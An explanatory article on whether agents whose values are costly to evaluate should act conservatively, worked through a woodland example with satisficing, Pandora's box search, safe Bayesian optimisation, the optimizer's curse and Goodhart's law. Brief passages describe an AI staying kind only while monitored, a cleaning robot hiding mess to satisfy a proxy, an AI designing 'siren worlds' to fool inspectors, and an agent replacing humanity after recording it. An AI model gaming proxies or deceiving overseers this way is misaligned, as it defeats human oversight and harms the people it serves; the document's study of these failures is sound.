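# Conservative action in agents whose values are costly to evaluate

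## The claim, and what makes values costly to evaluate

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses its actions by how good it expects the results to be, such as a person, a company, a chess program or a robot. Many real agents have values that are costly to evaluate, meaning that they need substantial computation, experience, human judgement or reflection to tell how good an outcome is. For example, a council considering a new reservoir cannot tell from the plans whether the town will be glad of it in forty years, and an AI system that drafts a legal brief may have no idea how good the brief is until a lawyer has spent an hour with it. Textbook treatments usually assume that an agent may be unsure what will happen but can tell at once how good any given outcome is.

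Conservative action means staying close to what would happen anyway, or to familiar behaviour, unless there is good evidence for a change. It may seem that agents whose values are costly to evaluate should act this way, preserving what exists and avoiding drastic, irreversible acts. Whether they should is a question about bounded rationality, which means choosing well under limits on time, information and computation.

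Suppose an agent has just become the manager of an old woodland. It can keep the wood, or it can clear it, sell the timber and rent out the land as pasture. Clearing the wood would take a season, but growing it back would take centuries, and the result would not be the same wood. The agent wants to do whatever is best, all things considered, for everyone with a stake in the place, but it has no easy way to find out which option that is.

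### An early statement of the claim

The argument for caution appeared early in a dispute about whether very intelligent machines would be kind. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, argued that greater intelligence and knowledge would not by themselves make an AI system treat people well. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarised Fox's presentation of the case, which was that kindness based on other people's power to monitor, punish and reward may lapse once nobody has such power over the machine, and that neither simple nor complex goals guarantee any other sort of kindness.

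A blog entry of 27 October 2010 covered the presentation, and the pseudonymous writer lukstafi answered it in late 2010 or early 2011 with a two-sentence post on the forum LessWrong, *The value of preserving reality*. If value lies in the environment and the agent has to discover it there, lukstafi argues, then the agent should not be hasty with the environment, "lest you destroy a higher value you haven't yet discovered". Above all, it should not replace highly complex systems, such as humans, with "low entropy" ones (roughly, regular systems with little left to find out about them), such as computer chips, before it has analysed the complex ones.

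A reader commenting on *The value of preserving reality* paraphrased it as saying that an agent that rebuilds the world around the best future it can predict may prevent a stranger and better future that it could not predict. The poster accepted this paraphrase and added that the agent does not have its reward function, the rule that gives a number to each state or action. It can guess the reward of a state it has never seen only by induction, extending the simplest pattern that fits the rewards it has seen. The poster called the hoped-for result "benevolence from uncertainty of value".

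The claim only requires analysis before replacement and does not forbid replacement. A manager who studied the woodland thoroughly and found nothing special there could clear it without going against anything lukstafi wrote. A commenter quickly pointed out that a machine might likewise record humanity in detail and then replace it. Undiscovered value could also lie in the pasture as easily as in the wood, and an agent that refuses to clear the wood may miss it. The argument therefore needs some difference between the two to favour the wood. The post relies on two differences, that the wood is more complex and that its destruction is final.

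### States, rewards and expected value

Reinforcement learning, the framework behind the post, is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. *Reward Machines* (2020) contains the standard definitions. At each step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. A transition probability $p(s'|s,a)$ says how likely each next state $s'$ is, and the reward function $r(s,a,s')$ gives the agent a number. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the agent's rule of conduct: for every state, the probability with which it takes each action. The agent looks for the policy that makes its expected discounted return as large as possible, where the return from time $t$ is

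$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big].$$

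An agent that knew all its Q-values would need nothing else to choose its actions, since it could take the highest-valued one in every state. But every Q-value is a sum of rewards, so if each reward takes a lot of resources to determine, a Q-value takes even more.

Suppose the woodland is worth 1 unit a year to everyone concerned if it is ordinary and 10 if it is exceptional, and that clearing it yields 15 units at once from the timber, then 1 unit a year from the pasture. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, 1 unit a year adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. So keeping the wood is worth 10 if it is ordinary and 100 if it is exceptional, while clearing it is worth 25 either way.

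The agent does not know which kind of wood it has. Its prior is the probability it assigns before looking, say 10% for "exceptional". The expected value of an option is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For keeping the wood, this is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 100 = 19$. A botanist then reports that the wood contains a lichen that grows in 80% of exceptional woods and 20% of ordinary ones. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for "exceptional", which is its probability after the evidence, is $0.08/(0.08+0.18)$, or about 31%. The expected value of keeping the wood rises to about 38.

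If the agent had to choose before the botanist's report, clearing the wood would be better, 25 against 19. Not knowing the wood's value is therefore not enough, alone, to favour keeping what exists. Patience also makes a large difference. At a discount factor of 0.99, one unit received every period is worth 100 in total. Keeping the wood is then worth 190 and clearing it 115, even without a botanist, mainly because the timber money comes only once.

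The default is what happens if the agent leaves things as they are, and a no-op is the action of doing nothing for one step. A woodland's default includes change, because old trees fall, deer eat the saplings and diseases arrive. A no-op can also do harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of how machine learning systems could cause accidents, points out that a robot carrying a heavy box is not being passive if it suddenly stops. The same is true of a forester who stops work with an oak sawn halfway through. The difference between the default and a no-op matters when designing an impact measure, which is a penalty on how much an agent changes the world.

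### Four sources of cost

Sometimes the agent has an exact rule for scoring outcomes, but the rule is slow to run. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses this problem by training a faster model to predict the reward. The method runs the exact rule only on cases chosen to improve the model's predictions in the states the agent actually visits. In the woodland, the slow part might be scoring flood protection. Simulating the whole valley under a century of rainfall could take a week of computer time for each felling plan. The delay is inconvenient but safe, because the agent can run the simulation without felling any trees.

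Experience is harder to get in advance. An agent can learn some rewards only by entering the state concerned, which is the case lukstafi had in mind, and for some options entering that state is irreversible. The manager can learn what the wood is like for walkers in May by waiting until May, but it can learn first-hand what the pasture is like only by making the pasture, which destroys the wood.

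Third, evaluation can require human judgement, which takes time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared work that AI models and human experts had produced for realistic tasks from 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, each comparison took over an hour on average. For that subset, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how much time AI saves, gives figures of 404 minutes for an expert to do a task, 109 minutes for an expert to review one, and about four and a half minutes for GPT-5, a 2025 model, to draft one. Reviewing the work therefore took about 24 times as long as drafting it. If an expert reviews every draft, the process can be at most 3.7 times as fast as the expert working alone, even if drafting is instant.

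An automated grader is cheaper than human experts but somewhat less reliable. The one that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so their verdicts were rather noisy too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same tradeoff in supervising powerful AI systems generally. It predicts that human oversight will stay too expensive to apply to every action, and that the AI judges used instead will be less accurate, and typically weaker than the systems they supervise.

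Researchers have built this cost into the learning problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees the reward for whatever it does. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that see a reward only if they choose to pay a query cost $c > 0$. The motive, according to *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), is that rewards often come from people, whose labour is a significant expense. The woodland manager faces such a cost whenever it considers commissioning another survey or calling another village meeting.

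Reflection is the last thing that can make values costly to evaluate. Someone may hold that the best outcome is the one they would endorse after thinking about it far longer and better than anyone ever has. In AI research, EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* uses that name for specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* describes the utility of a world as how good the article's author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely enough that a computer could in principle work it out, given an enormously long run, though he did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

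In the woodland case, the value of clearing would be whatever the people concerned would conclude about it with full information and centuries to discuss it. The agent can only estimate that conclusion, and there may be nothing definite to estimate. A contributor to the discussion of *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* raised the possibility that different ways of idealising someone's reflection lead to very different results and never converge. If so, "costly" is the wrong word for such values, because no amount of further thought would settle them.

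### Costly, unknown and wrongly specified

Amodei and colleagues distinguished accidents caused by a wrong objective from those caused by an objective that is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". In the second case, the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of checking it, such as asking a person, but cannot check very often. A value may also be unknown, with no test for it at all. There may be no test, for example, for whether the beetles in the dead wood have experiences that matter morally.

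A wrongly specified value can be the easiest of all to evaluate. If the manager is told to maximise income per hectare, it can do the sum in a second and clear the wood without any doubt. Any argument for caution based on the difficulty of evaluation gives such an agent no reason to hesitate, because the agent sees nothing missing from its verdict. The argument helps only where the agent represents its own verdict as incomplete.

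In practice the categories overlap. Until the agent evaluates a costly value, that value is also unknown, and the agent has to treat it like any other unknown value, with a prior. The difference is that the agent can turn this prior into a posterior by spending resources on an evaluation. The agent in *The value of preserving reality* belongs in this overlap, since it begins without its reward function and learns about it by examining the world.

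The other overlap is more dangerous. When the true objective takes too much time or effort to evaluate, designers and agents use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it, and the proxy may be wrong. Amodei and colleagues described an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after a few hours of detailed inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that pursues visible cleanliness hard enough has a reason to hide the mess. Similarly, a woodland manager that cannot afford a full ecological survey might count birds at dawn instead. It could then raise its score by putting up feeders along the edge, even if it felled all the trees behind them.

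Four mechanisms might lead from costly evaluation to conservative action. First, evaluation cost may keep an agent at the default, because looking for something better would use up more than the improvement is worth. Second, noisy estimates may give the agent reason to distrust the plan that looks best, because the highest of many rough estimates is often highest because of a lucky error. Third, it may be worth delaying an irreversible action such as felling a wood, because later information could change the agent's mind when it can no longer undo the felling. Fourth, the existing world may hold evidence about value, because a wood that people have spared for centuries may have survived for reasons the agent hasn't found yet.

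## Choosing when each evaluation has a cost

When each evaluation uses time or other resources, an agent has to decide how much to evaluate as well as which option to take. An exercise in the decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent that can turn left, turn right, or sit down to compute the expected value of both turns and then take the better one. If computing takes any time or effort, one of the two turns generally has a higher expected value than sitting down to compute. So an agent that could pick the better turn without computing should do so.

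Real agents often can't do this. The same book describes a hypothetical offer of £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The factors, 181 and 457, follow from arithmetic that everyone accepts, but hardly anyone could find them in time.

Habits and plans reduce how much an agent has to compute. Someone who has settled on a plan can usually follow it without further thought until surprising news arrives. This is conservative in the sense that the agent goes on doing what it did before. But continuing a habit can still be destructive, as when a timber firm that routinely clears woods saves effort by clearing another one.

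### Satisficing

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people with limited time and information satisfice, meaning they consider their options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, without evaluating the rest.

How good is good enough? Lecture slides on bounded rationality from Columbia University derive the standard from the cost of looking. Suppose the value $u$ of each option comes from the same known distribution, and looking at one more option costs $k$. The standard $u^*$ is the number that satisfies

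$$k = E[\max(u - u^*, 0)].$$

The right-hand side is the average amount by which one more option would improve on $u^*$. The agent keeps looking until it finds an option worth more than $u^*$. If a management plan for the woodland is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 16, $u^*$ is about 10.3 when assessing a plan costs 1 and about 4.7 when it costs 4.

Expensive evaluation therefore lowers the standard a plan must meet for the agent to accept it. This protects the wood only if its present state already meets that standard. A manager who values the present wood at 3 will keep looking, and may well accept the first plan worth more than 4.7, even if that plan is to clear everything.

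### The value of a computation

An agent can also evaluate an option partially, by thinking a little more about it without settling its value. In the late 1980s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald began to treat each step of thinking as an action with its own value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of this value, which is the expected improvement in the final decision from doing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and takes the action that currently looks best.

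If the agent does only one more computation, the value is

$$E\big[\max_a \mu'_a\big] - \max_a \mu_a - \text{cost},$$

where $\mu_a$ is the agent's present estimate of the value of action $a$ and $\mu'_a$ is its estimate afterwards. Take the botanist's report on the woodland. Before it, clearing looked better than keeping, 25 against 19. There is a 26% chance that the botanist finds the lichen, in which case keeping the wood is worth about 38. Otherwise the manager clears it for 25. The average is about 28.3, so the report is worth about 3.3, and the manager should not pay more than that for it.

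The same report is worth nothing to the more patient manager, whose discount factor is 0.99. Even if the botanist finds no lichen, keeping the wood is worth about 124, against 115 for clearing it, so this manager keeps the wood either way. The report contains as much information as before, but it can't change the decision. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) draws this distinction in general terms and works out when gaining information and improving the decision coincide.

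Finding the best sequence of computations is itself a computation, and often a very long one. A common shortcut is to act as if at most one more computation were possible. *Selecting Computations* (2014) proves that whenever this short-sighted policy would compute, the optimal policy would too. But the short-sighted policy can stop too early, because the optimal policy sometimes computes when the short-sighted one would not.

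For instance, suppose keeping the wood is worth 10, and clearing it for pasture is worth 16 if the soil is rich and the ground drains well, and 0 otherwise. Each condition has an even chance of holding, independently of the other. A favorable soil survey raises the estimate for the pasture from 4 to 8, which is still below 10, so that survey alone can't change the decision. The same is true of a drainage survey. Together, the two surveys have a one-in-four chance of showing that the pasture is worth 16, which is 6 more than the wood, so they are worth 1.5 on average before their cost. If each survey costs 0.5, the manager should order one, and then order the other only if the first result is favorable. A short-sighted manager, which judges each survey separately, orders neither and keeps the wood. It does so because it fails to plan its evaluations, not because it is cautious, and it would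 clear the wood just as readily if the starting values were reversed.

The single-step assumption can still work well in practice, although Russell and Wefald (1989) showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that it is untenable in general. Their program for the board game Othello, which used this assumption, soundly beat a program using alpha-beta search, a standard method of looking ahead. It examined significantly fewer positions and scored them in the same way as its opponent.

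Today's AI models do not seem to ration their thinking in quite this way. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When these models divide a shared budget of text between problems, the number of points at stake only weakly affects how they divide it.

### Weitzman's boxes

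*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of the problem in which the options differ. An agent called Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each contains a reward of unknown value $V$, drawn from its own known distribution, and opening it costs $c$. She also has a fallback, which she can collect at any time. She may open as many boxes as she likes, one after another, but she keeps only one reward.

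Leaving delays aside, each box has a reservation value $z$, defined by

$$c = E[\max(V - z, 0)].$$

A box's reservation value $z$ is the value of a reward in hand that would leave Pandora indifferent between stopping with it and paying to open the box. The optimal policy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop once the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. When the boxes are identical, this is the satisficer's stopping rule.

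Suppose the default is worth 10 and a proposed change is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 16. The change beats the default 6 times in 16, and by 3 on average when it does, so inspecting it gains $\frac{6}{16} \times 3 = 1.125$ on average before the cost of inspection. If inspection costs 1, the reservation value is about 10.3, just above the default, and the agent should inspect. If it costs 2, the reservation value is 8, below the default, and the agent should not. At any cost above 1.125, the agent keeps the default even though it knows the change may well be better.

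Evaluation cost can keep an agent at the default, but it can also lead the agent to try long shots. In one of Weitzman's examples, a firm can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At 10% interest per period, alpha alone has an expected value of 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the firm should develop omega first, because a success would end the search. Omega's reservation value is about 58 and alpha's is about 56.

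The reservation value does not depend on how the rewards below it are distributed. If every outcome worth less than 10 in the woodland example were a disaster, the manager should still accept a cost of up to 1.125 to inspect the change, because it could decline the change if inspection revealed a disaster.

This reasoning assumes that inspecting a box is harmless. In a footnote, Weitzman allowed for a chance that inspection causes a catastrophic accident that wipes out all rewards, including the fallback. With free inspection and no accidents, the agent in the example gets 11.125 on average. If the chance of an accident is above about 10%, that average falls below the 10 it gets without inspecting, and the agent should not inspect even when inspection is free.

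### Changing without looking

Weitzman also assumed that Pandora cannot take a box without opening it. But a manager can physically clear a wood it has never surveyed. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) removes the assumption, so the agent can pay to inspect a box, take it without inspecting it, or keep what it has.

Suppose the default is still worth 10, but the change is now equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 22. The change is worth 11 on average, so an agent that cannot inspect it should make it. Inspection helps only if it reveals that the change is worse than the default. This has a probability of 10/22, and the average shortfall is then 5, so inspection is worth $\frac{10}{22} \times 5$, or about 2.27. If inspection costs more than this, the agent makes the change without looking and has a 45% chance of ending up worse off.

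| Cost of inspection | Change worth 0 to 16 | Change worth 0 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspect | Inspect |
| 2 | Keep the default | Inspect |
| 3 | Keep the default | Change without looking |

The agent is equally rational in both columns, and in both a higher cost makes it stop evaluating and take whichever option has the higher average. **Evaluation cost alone therefore produces caution only if the default is better than the average change.** If the average change is better, it produces recklessness. Whether existing things tend to be better than their average replacement is a separate question, which depends on what we can infer about their value from the fact that they exist.

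The original woodland figures illustrate recklessness. Clearing was worth 25, and keeping was worth 100 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. A conclusive survey would raise the manager's expected result from 25 to 32.5, so it is worth 7.5. If the survey costs more than that, the manager clears the wood without surveying it and destroys an exceptional wood one time in ten.

For a single box, Doval's policy uses two cutoffs. One is Weitzman's reservation value. The other is a backup value $x_B$, defined by

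$$c = E[\max(x_B - V, 0)].$$

If the default is worth less than the backup value, the agent takes the change without inspecting it. If the default is worth more than the reservation value, the agent keeps the default. In between, the agent inspects. When the change is worth 0 to 22 and inspection costs 1, the cutoffs are about 6.6 and 15.4. The cutoffs move closer together as the cost rises, and meet at the average, 11, when it reaches 2.75. Above that cost, the agent should never inspect, whatever the default is worth. Inspection is most valuable when the default is worth the same as the average change, because the agent then has no reason to prefer either before inspecting.

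The decision to take a box unseen depends on the worst outcomes, unlike the reservation value. Suppose the change worth 0 to 22 has its lowest slice, from 0 to 1, replaced with a disaster worth −100. This 1 in 22 chance of disaster lowers the average from 11 to about 6.4, so the agent will no longer make the change without inspecting it. It will inspect the change if doing so costs at most about 3.27, and otherwise it keeps the default. A small chance of disaster is enough to make the agent cautious, provided the agent knows about it.

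With several boxes, optional inspection can also change the best order of search. In Doval's example, a student has offers from two schools and no other plans. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and school B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. Visiting either school costs 0.25. If the student had to visit a school before enrolling, Weitzman's rule would put A first, but a student who can enrol without a visit should start with B. If B turns out to be worth 0, the student should enrol at A without visiting. If B is worth 3, the student should visit A before choosing.

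When there are more boxes, the best order may depend on what the agent finds along the way, whereas a fixed order is optimal when inspection is compulsory, as *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) notes. The general problem is NP-hard, according to the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), meaning roughly that no known method solves every large case quickly. However, an efficient method can get as close to the best policy as one likes. So an agent trying to limit evaluation may face a hard computation in deciding how to do it.

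If the law requires a full survey before any felling, inspection is compulsory again, as in Weitzman's problem, and a high survey cost now protects the wood. If the change is worth between 0 and 22, the manager pays for a survey only if it costs no more than about 3.27, and otherwise keeps the default. A survey cost of 4 would therefore make the manager keep a wood worth 10 and give up a change worth 11 on average.

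### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Often the only way to evaluate an option is to try it. An engineer tuning a flying robot tests a setting by flying with it, and a bad setting may crash the robot. Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding a good option in few such trials. These methods keep a statistical model of how good each option is and use it to choose the next trial. The method in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) chooses trials by Weitzman's reservation values.

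Ordinary Bayesian optimisation may try something terrible if it stands to learn enough from it. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm, SafeOpt, that aims never to try an option worth less than a threshold $h$. It needs a seed set, which is one or more options that the designer already knows to be acceptable. It then repeats these steps:

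1. From the trials so far, compute a lower bound $\ell(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)$ on the value of each option $x$.
2. Update the safe set. An option $x'$ belongs to it if some option $x$ already in the set satisfies $\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between the two options and $L$ is the most that value can change per unit of distance.
3. Within the safe set, find the possible expanders, whose trial could, if it went well, add new options to the set.
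4. Also find the possible maximisers, whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set.
5. Try whichever expander or maximiser has the widest gap between its bounds.

Suppose the woodland manager is deciding what share of the trees to fell when thinning, and can try each share on a separate plot. It knows that felling 10% is acceptable. Let the threshold be 5, the lower bound at 10% be 8, and the value change by at most 0.5 for each percentage point. The manager can then treat any share from 4% to 16% as safe. If it tries 16% and the lower bound there is 7, the safe set extends to 20%.

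The bounds come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. SafeOpt makes two smoothness assumptions, that value changes no faster than the limit $L$ and that the designer knows an upper bound on the function's norm, a single number for how large and uneven the function is overall. Sui and colleagues proved that if both assumptions hold and the noise in the trials is limited, then with high probability SafeOpt never tries an unacceptable option and, after enough trials, comes close to the best option it can reach.

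SafeOpt may be unable to reach some good options. If felling 30% of the trees is unacceptable but felling 60% would be excellent, the manager may never get to 60%, because it would have to pass through 30%. SafeOpt also assumes that a trial does not change the conditions for later trials, so the manager needs separate plots, because it cannot fell 16% of a plot and then go back to 10%.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film recommendations and on measurements of electrical stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries. In both tests, it explored a large part of the reachable options and only very rarely chose one below the threshold. An ordinary algorithm without the safety rule soon chose options below the threshold. For one viewer who loved *Return of the Jedi*, the ordinary algorithm's fourth suggestion was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the viewer had rated below the threshold.

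A simpler method always picked the most promising option within the safe set. In tests on artificial problems, it sometimes got stuck because it never tried the mediocre options at the edge of the set, which it needed to widen the set. To improve, a cautious agent has to use some of its evaluations on options it does not expect to keep.

The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) records that engineers have used safe Bayesian optimisation on quadrotors, walking robots and other machines. But the safety guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) pointed out that engineers have no reliable way to bound the norm from what they usually know about a machine. It also reported that earlier implementations had replaced the proven error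 margins with rules of thumb, which voids the guarantee. Both problems led to safety violations in the paper's experiments. The alternative it proposed relies only on a known $L$ and limited noise for safety, and engineers can more often justify these assumptions.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead estimated the norm from the trials. On an artificial function whose true norm was 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe options when they set its bound on the norm to 1. With a bound of 25, it was so cautious that it missed the best option in the trials available. Their own method found the best option without trying unsafe ones. It still assumes that the unknown function resembles the random functions it generates for comparison, so the designer has to trust an assumption with either method.

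SafeOpt's safety threshold is a fixed number. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026) instead measured safety against a default in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*. In their main example, a new medical treatment must do no worse than the standard one, within some tolerance. No one can observe how the standard treatment would have worked for a patient who got the new one, so their method uses past patients to make a high-end estimate of the standard treatment's outcome and compares the new treatment with that. In tests on simulated chemical reactions and film ratings, the method kept violations below the rate the user had chosen, and most of the violations it flagged were false alarms.

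The method can also choose the default, which always counts as safe. Avery and colleagues warn that the method may be overly conservative and keep returning to the default if the estimates of how the default would have done are too uncertain or the tolerance is very small.

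## Why the change that looks best tends to be overrated

An agent that lacks the resources to evaluate its options properly can estimate their values roughly instead. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that if the agent takes these estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one, it should expect that option to be worth less than estimated. This is true even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for any given option average out to zero. An option often ranks first partly because its value was overestimated.

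Suppose the woodland manager compares three plans that each have a true value of 0, and its errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages about 0.85, so the manager can expect the plan it chooses to fall short of its estimate by that much. With thirty plans the figure is about 2, according to the LessWrong post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. The post defines an option's true value as the one the agent would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, so the optimizer's curse results directly from costly evaluation.

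The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the gaps are one standard deviation of the error, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations on average, more than twice the figure first published. If the gaps are three standard deviations, it picks the best option 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

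### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. Suppose the true values of the possible changes have a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the errors have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $n$, the noise. Then the expected true value of a change, given its estimate, is

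$$\text{posterior mean} = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m).$$

The fraction is how much of the estimate's distance from $m$ the agent should believe. It is a half if the noise is as large as the real spread of values, and a tenth if the noise is three times as large as that spread.

Suppose the default, keeping the wood as it is, is worth 0, and there are 100 independent plans for changing the wood, whose true values are normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 16 of the plans would be improvements. If the noise in each estimate also has a standard deviation of 1, the estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking plan has an estimate of about +2.5 on average. Its true value averages only about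 +0.8, but that is still better than the default, so the manager should adopt it.

With noise of 3, the best-looking plan has an estimate of about +6.9, but its true value averages about −0.2. The manager should therefore keep the wood, even though this plan looks far better than the winner in the first case. About 16 of the plans would still be improvements, but the manager can't tell which.

In general, a change beats a default worth 0 only if its estimate is above $-m\,n^2/s^2$. With a prior mean of −1, this threshold is 1 when the noise is 1 and 9 when the noise is 3. When the noise is 3, at least one of the 100 plans passes the threshold about one time in thirteen, so the corrected agent is cautious but does not refuse every change.

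If the prior mean is 0, the threshold is 0 whatever the noise, but if the prior mean is positive, more noise lowers the threshold. With a prior mean of +1 and noise of 3, the manager should keep the wood only if every plan has an estimate below −9.

| Prior mean | Noise | Average highest estimate | Average true value of that plan | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | +2.5 | +0.8 | Change |
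| −1 | 3 | +6.9 | −0.2 | Default |
| 0 | 1 | +3.5 | +1.8 | Change |
| 0 | 3 | +7.9 | +0.8 | Change |

Noisy estimates therefore favour the default only if the average change is worse than the default. If the average change is at least as good, the agent should still pick the plan that looks best, though it should expect that plan to turn out worse than estimated. Evaluation cost makes the agent cautious under much the same condition.

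The correction can change the order of plans when some estimates are noisier than others, but never when the plans share the same prior and the same noise. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box has an almost exact label that reads 50. The other nine have very noisy labels, the highest of which reads 60. Each of those nine boxes actually contains 45 coins, so the agent should take the box marked 50.

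Other commenters asked where the prior should come from. As a 2026 blog post also titled *The optimizer’s curse* notes, Smith and Winkler's analysis is hierarchical, which means roughly that the agent can learn about the prior from the whole batch of estimates. In the noisy woodland case, the average of the 100 estimates would usually be within about 0.3 of the true mean, −1. The spread of the true values is harder to learn, because the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the estimates is about 10, and noise accounts for 9 of that. With only 100 plans, the total is uncertain by about 1.4, which is more than the remaining 1, so the manager could hardly tell whether the plans differ in value.

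This method also fails if the errors are biased in one direction. If the consultant who drew up the plans also rated them, and added 2 to every rating, the average would be +1 and the whole batch would look promising. A new estimate of the winning plan from someone else is a useful check, because the error in that estimate did not affect the manager's choice.

### Goodhart's law

An agent may also replace evaluation with a proxy, such as the dawn bird count that stood in for a full ecological survey. Goodhart's law is roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, two of which require only selection for a high score.

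In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. This is the optimizer's curse again. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is fairly mild. In the normal model above, a higher score still means a higher true value on average, though the gain is smaller than the score suggests.

The extremal form can be much worse. Worlds in which the proxy takes an extreme value may differ greatly from the ordinary worlds in which people saw it track the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds what they were designed for, so the usual relation between measured wind speed and damage no longer holds. More birds may well mean a healthier wood across ordinary woods, but the highest count may come from a row of feeders beside a felled wood.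 The Bayesian correction doesn't help much here if the agent estimated the noise from ordinary woods.

Stuart Armstrong's post *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes a case of this, in which someone searches all possible future worlds for the one that looks best on inspection. A siren world is one that an AI has designed to look wonderful to the inspector while being terrible in ways the inspector does not check. A large enough search may also find such a world by chance, so the argument does not depend on a designer. Armstrong concludes that constrained or imperfect searches work better than unconstrained ones.

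Suppose a search covers 1,000 good worlds with scores between 90 and 95, and 10 impostors that score 99. Taking the highest score always yields an impostor, while picking at random from everything above 90 yields a good world 99% of the time. But if 100,000 mediocre worlds also score above 90, a random pick will almost certainly be mediocre. Searching less hard avoids the impostors, but it doesn't help find worlds that are good in the respects nobody checked.

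### Leaving out part of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a proxy that omits some of the things people value. A state of the world consists of $L$ attributes, each with a lower bound, and true utility $U$ increases with each attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are feasible, where the constraint function $C$ also increases with each attribute. The agent's proxy increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

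If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the agent could raise its score by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

The philosopher Sven Neth gives a simple example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. It has two attributes, $x$ and $y$, which could be a woodland's timber income and its wildlife. True utility is $x + y$, neither attribute can fall below 0, and limited resources mean that $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose both start at 3 and the agent maximises timber alone. It might first use up the spare resources, which raises $x$ to 3.58 and the total to 6.58. After that it can gain timber only by reducing wildlife, and it ends with $x$ at 4.25, $y$ at 0 and a total of 4.25.

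Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but can include only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, true utility eventually falls below where it started.

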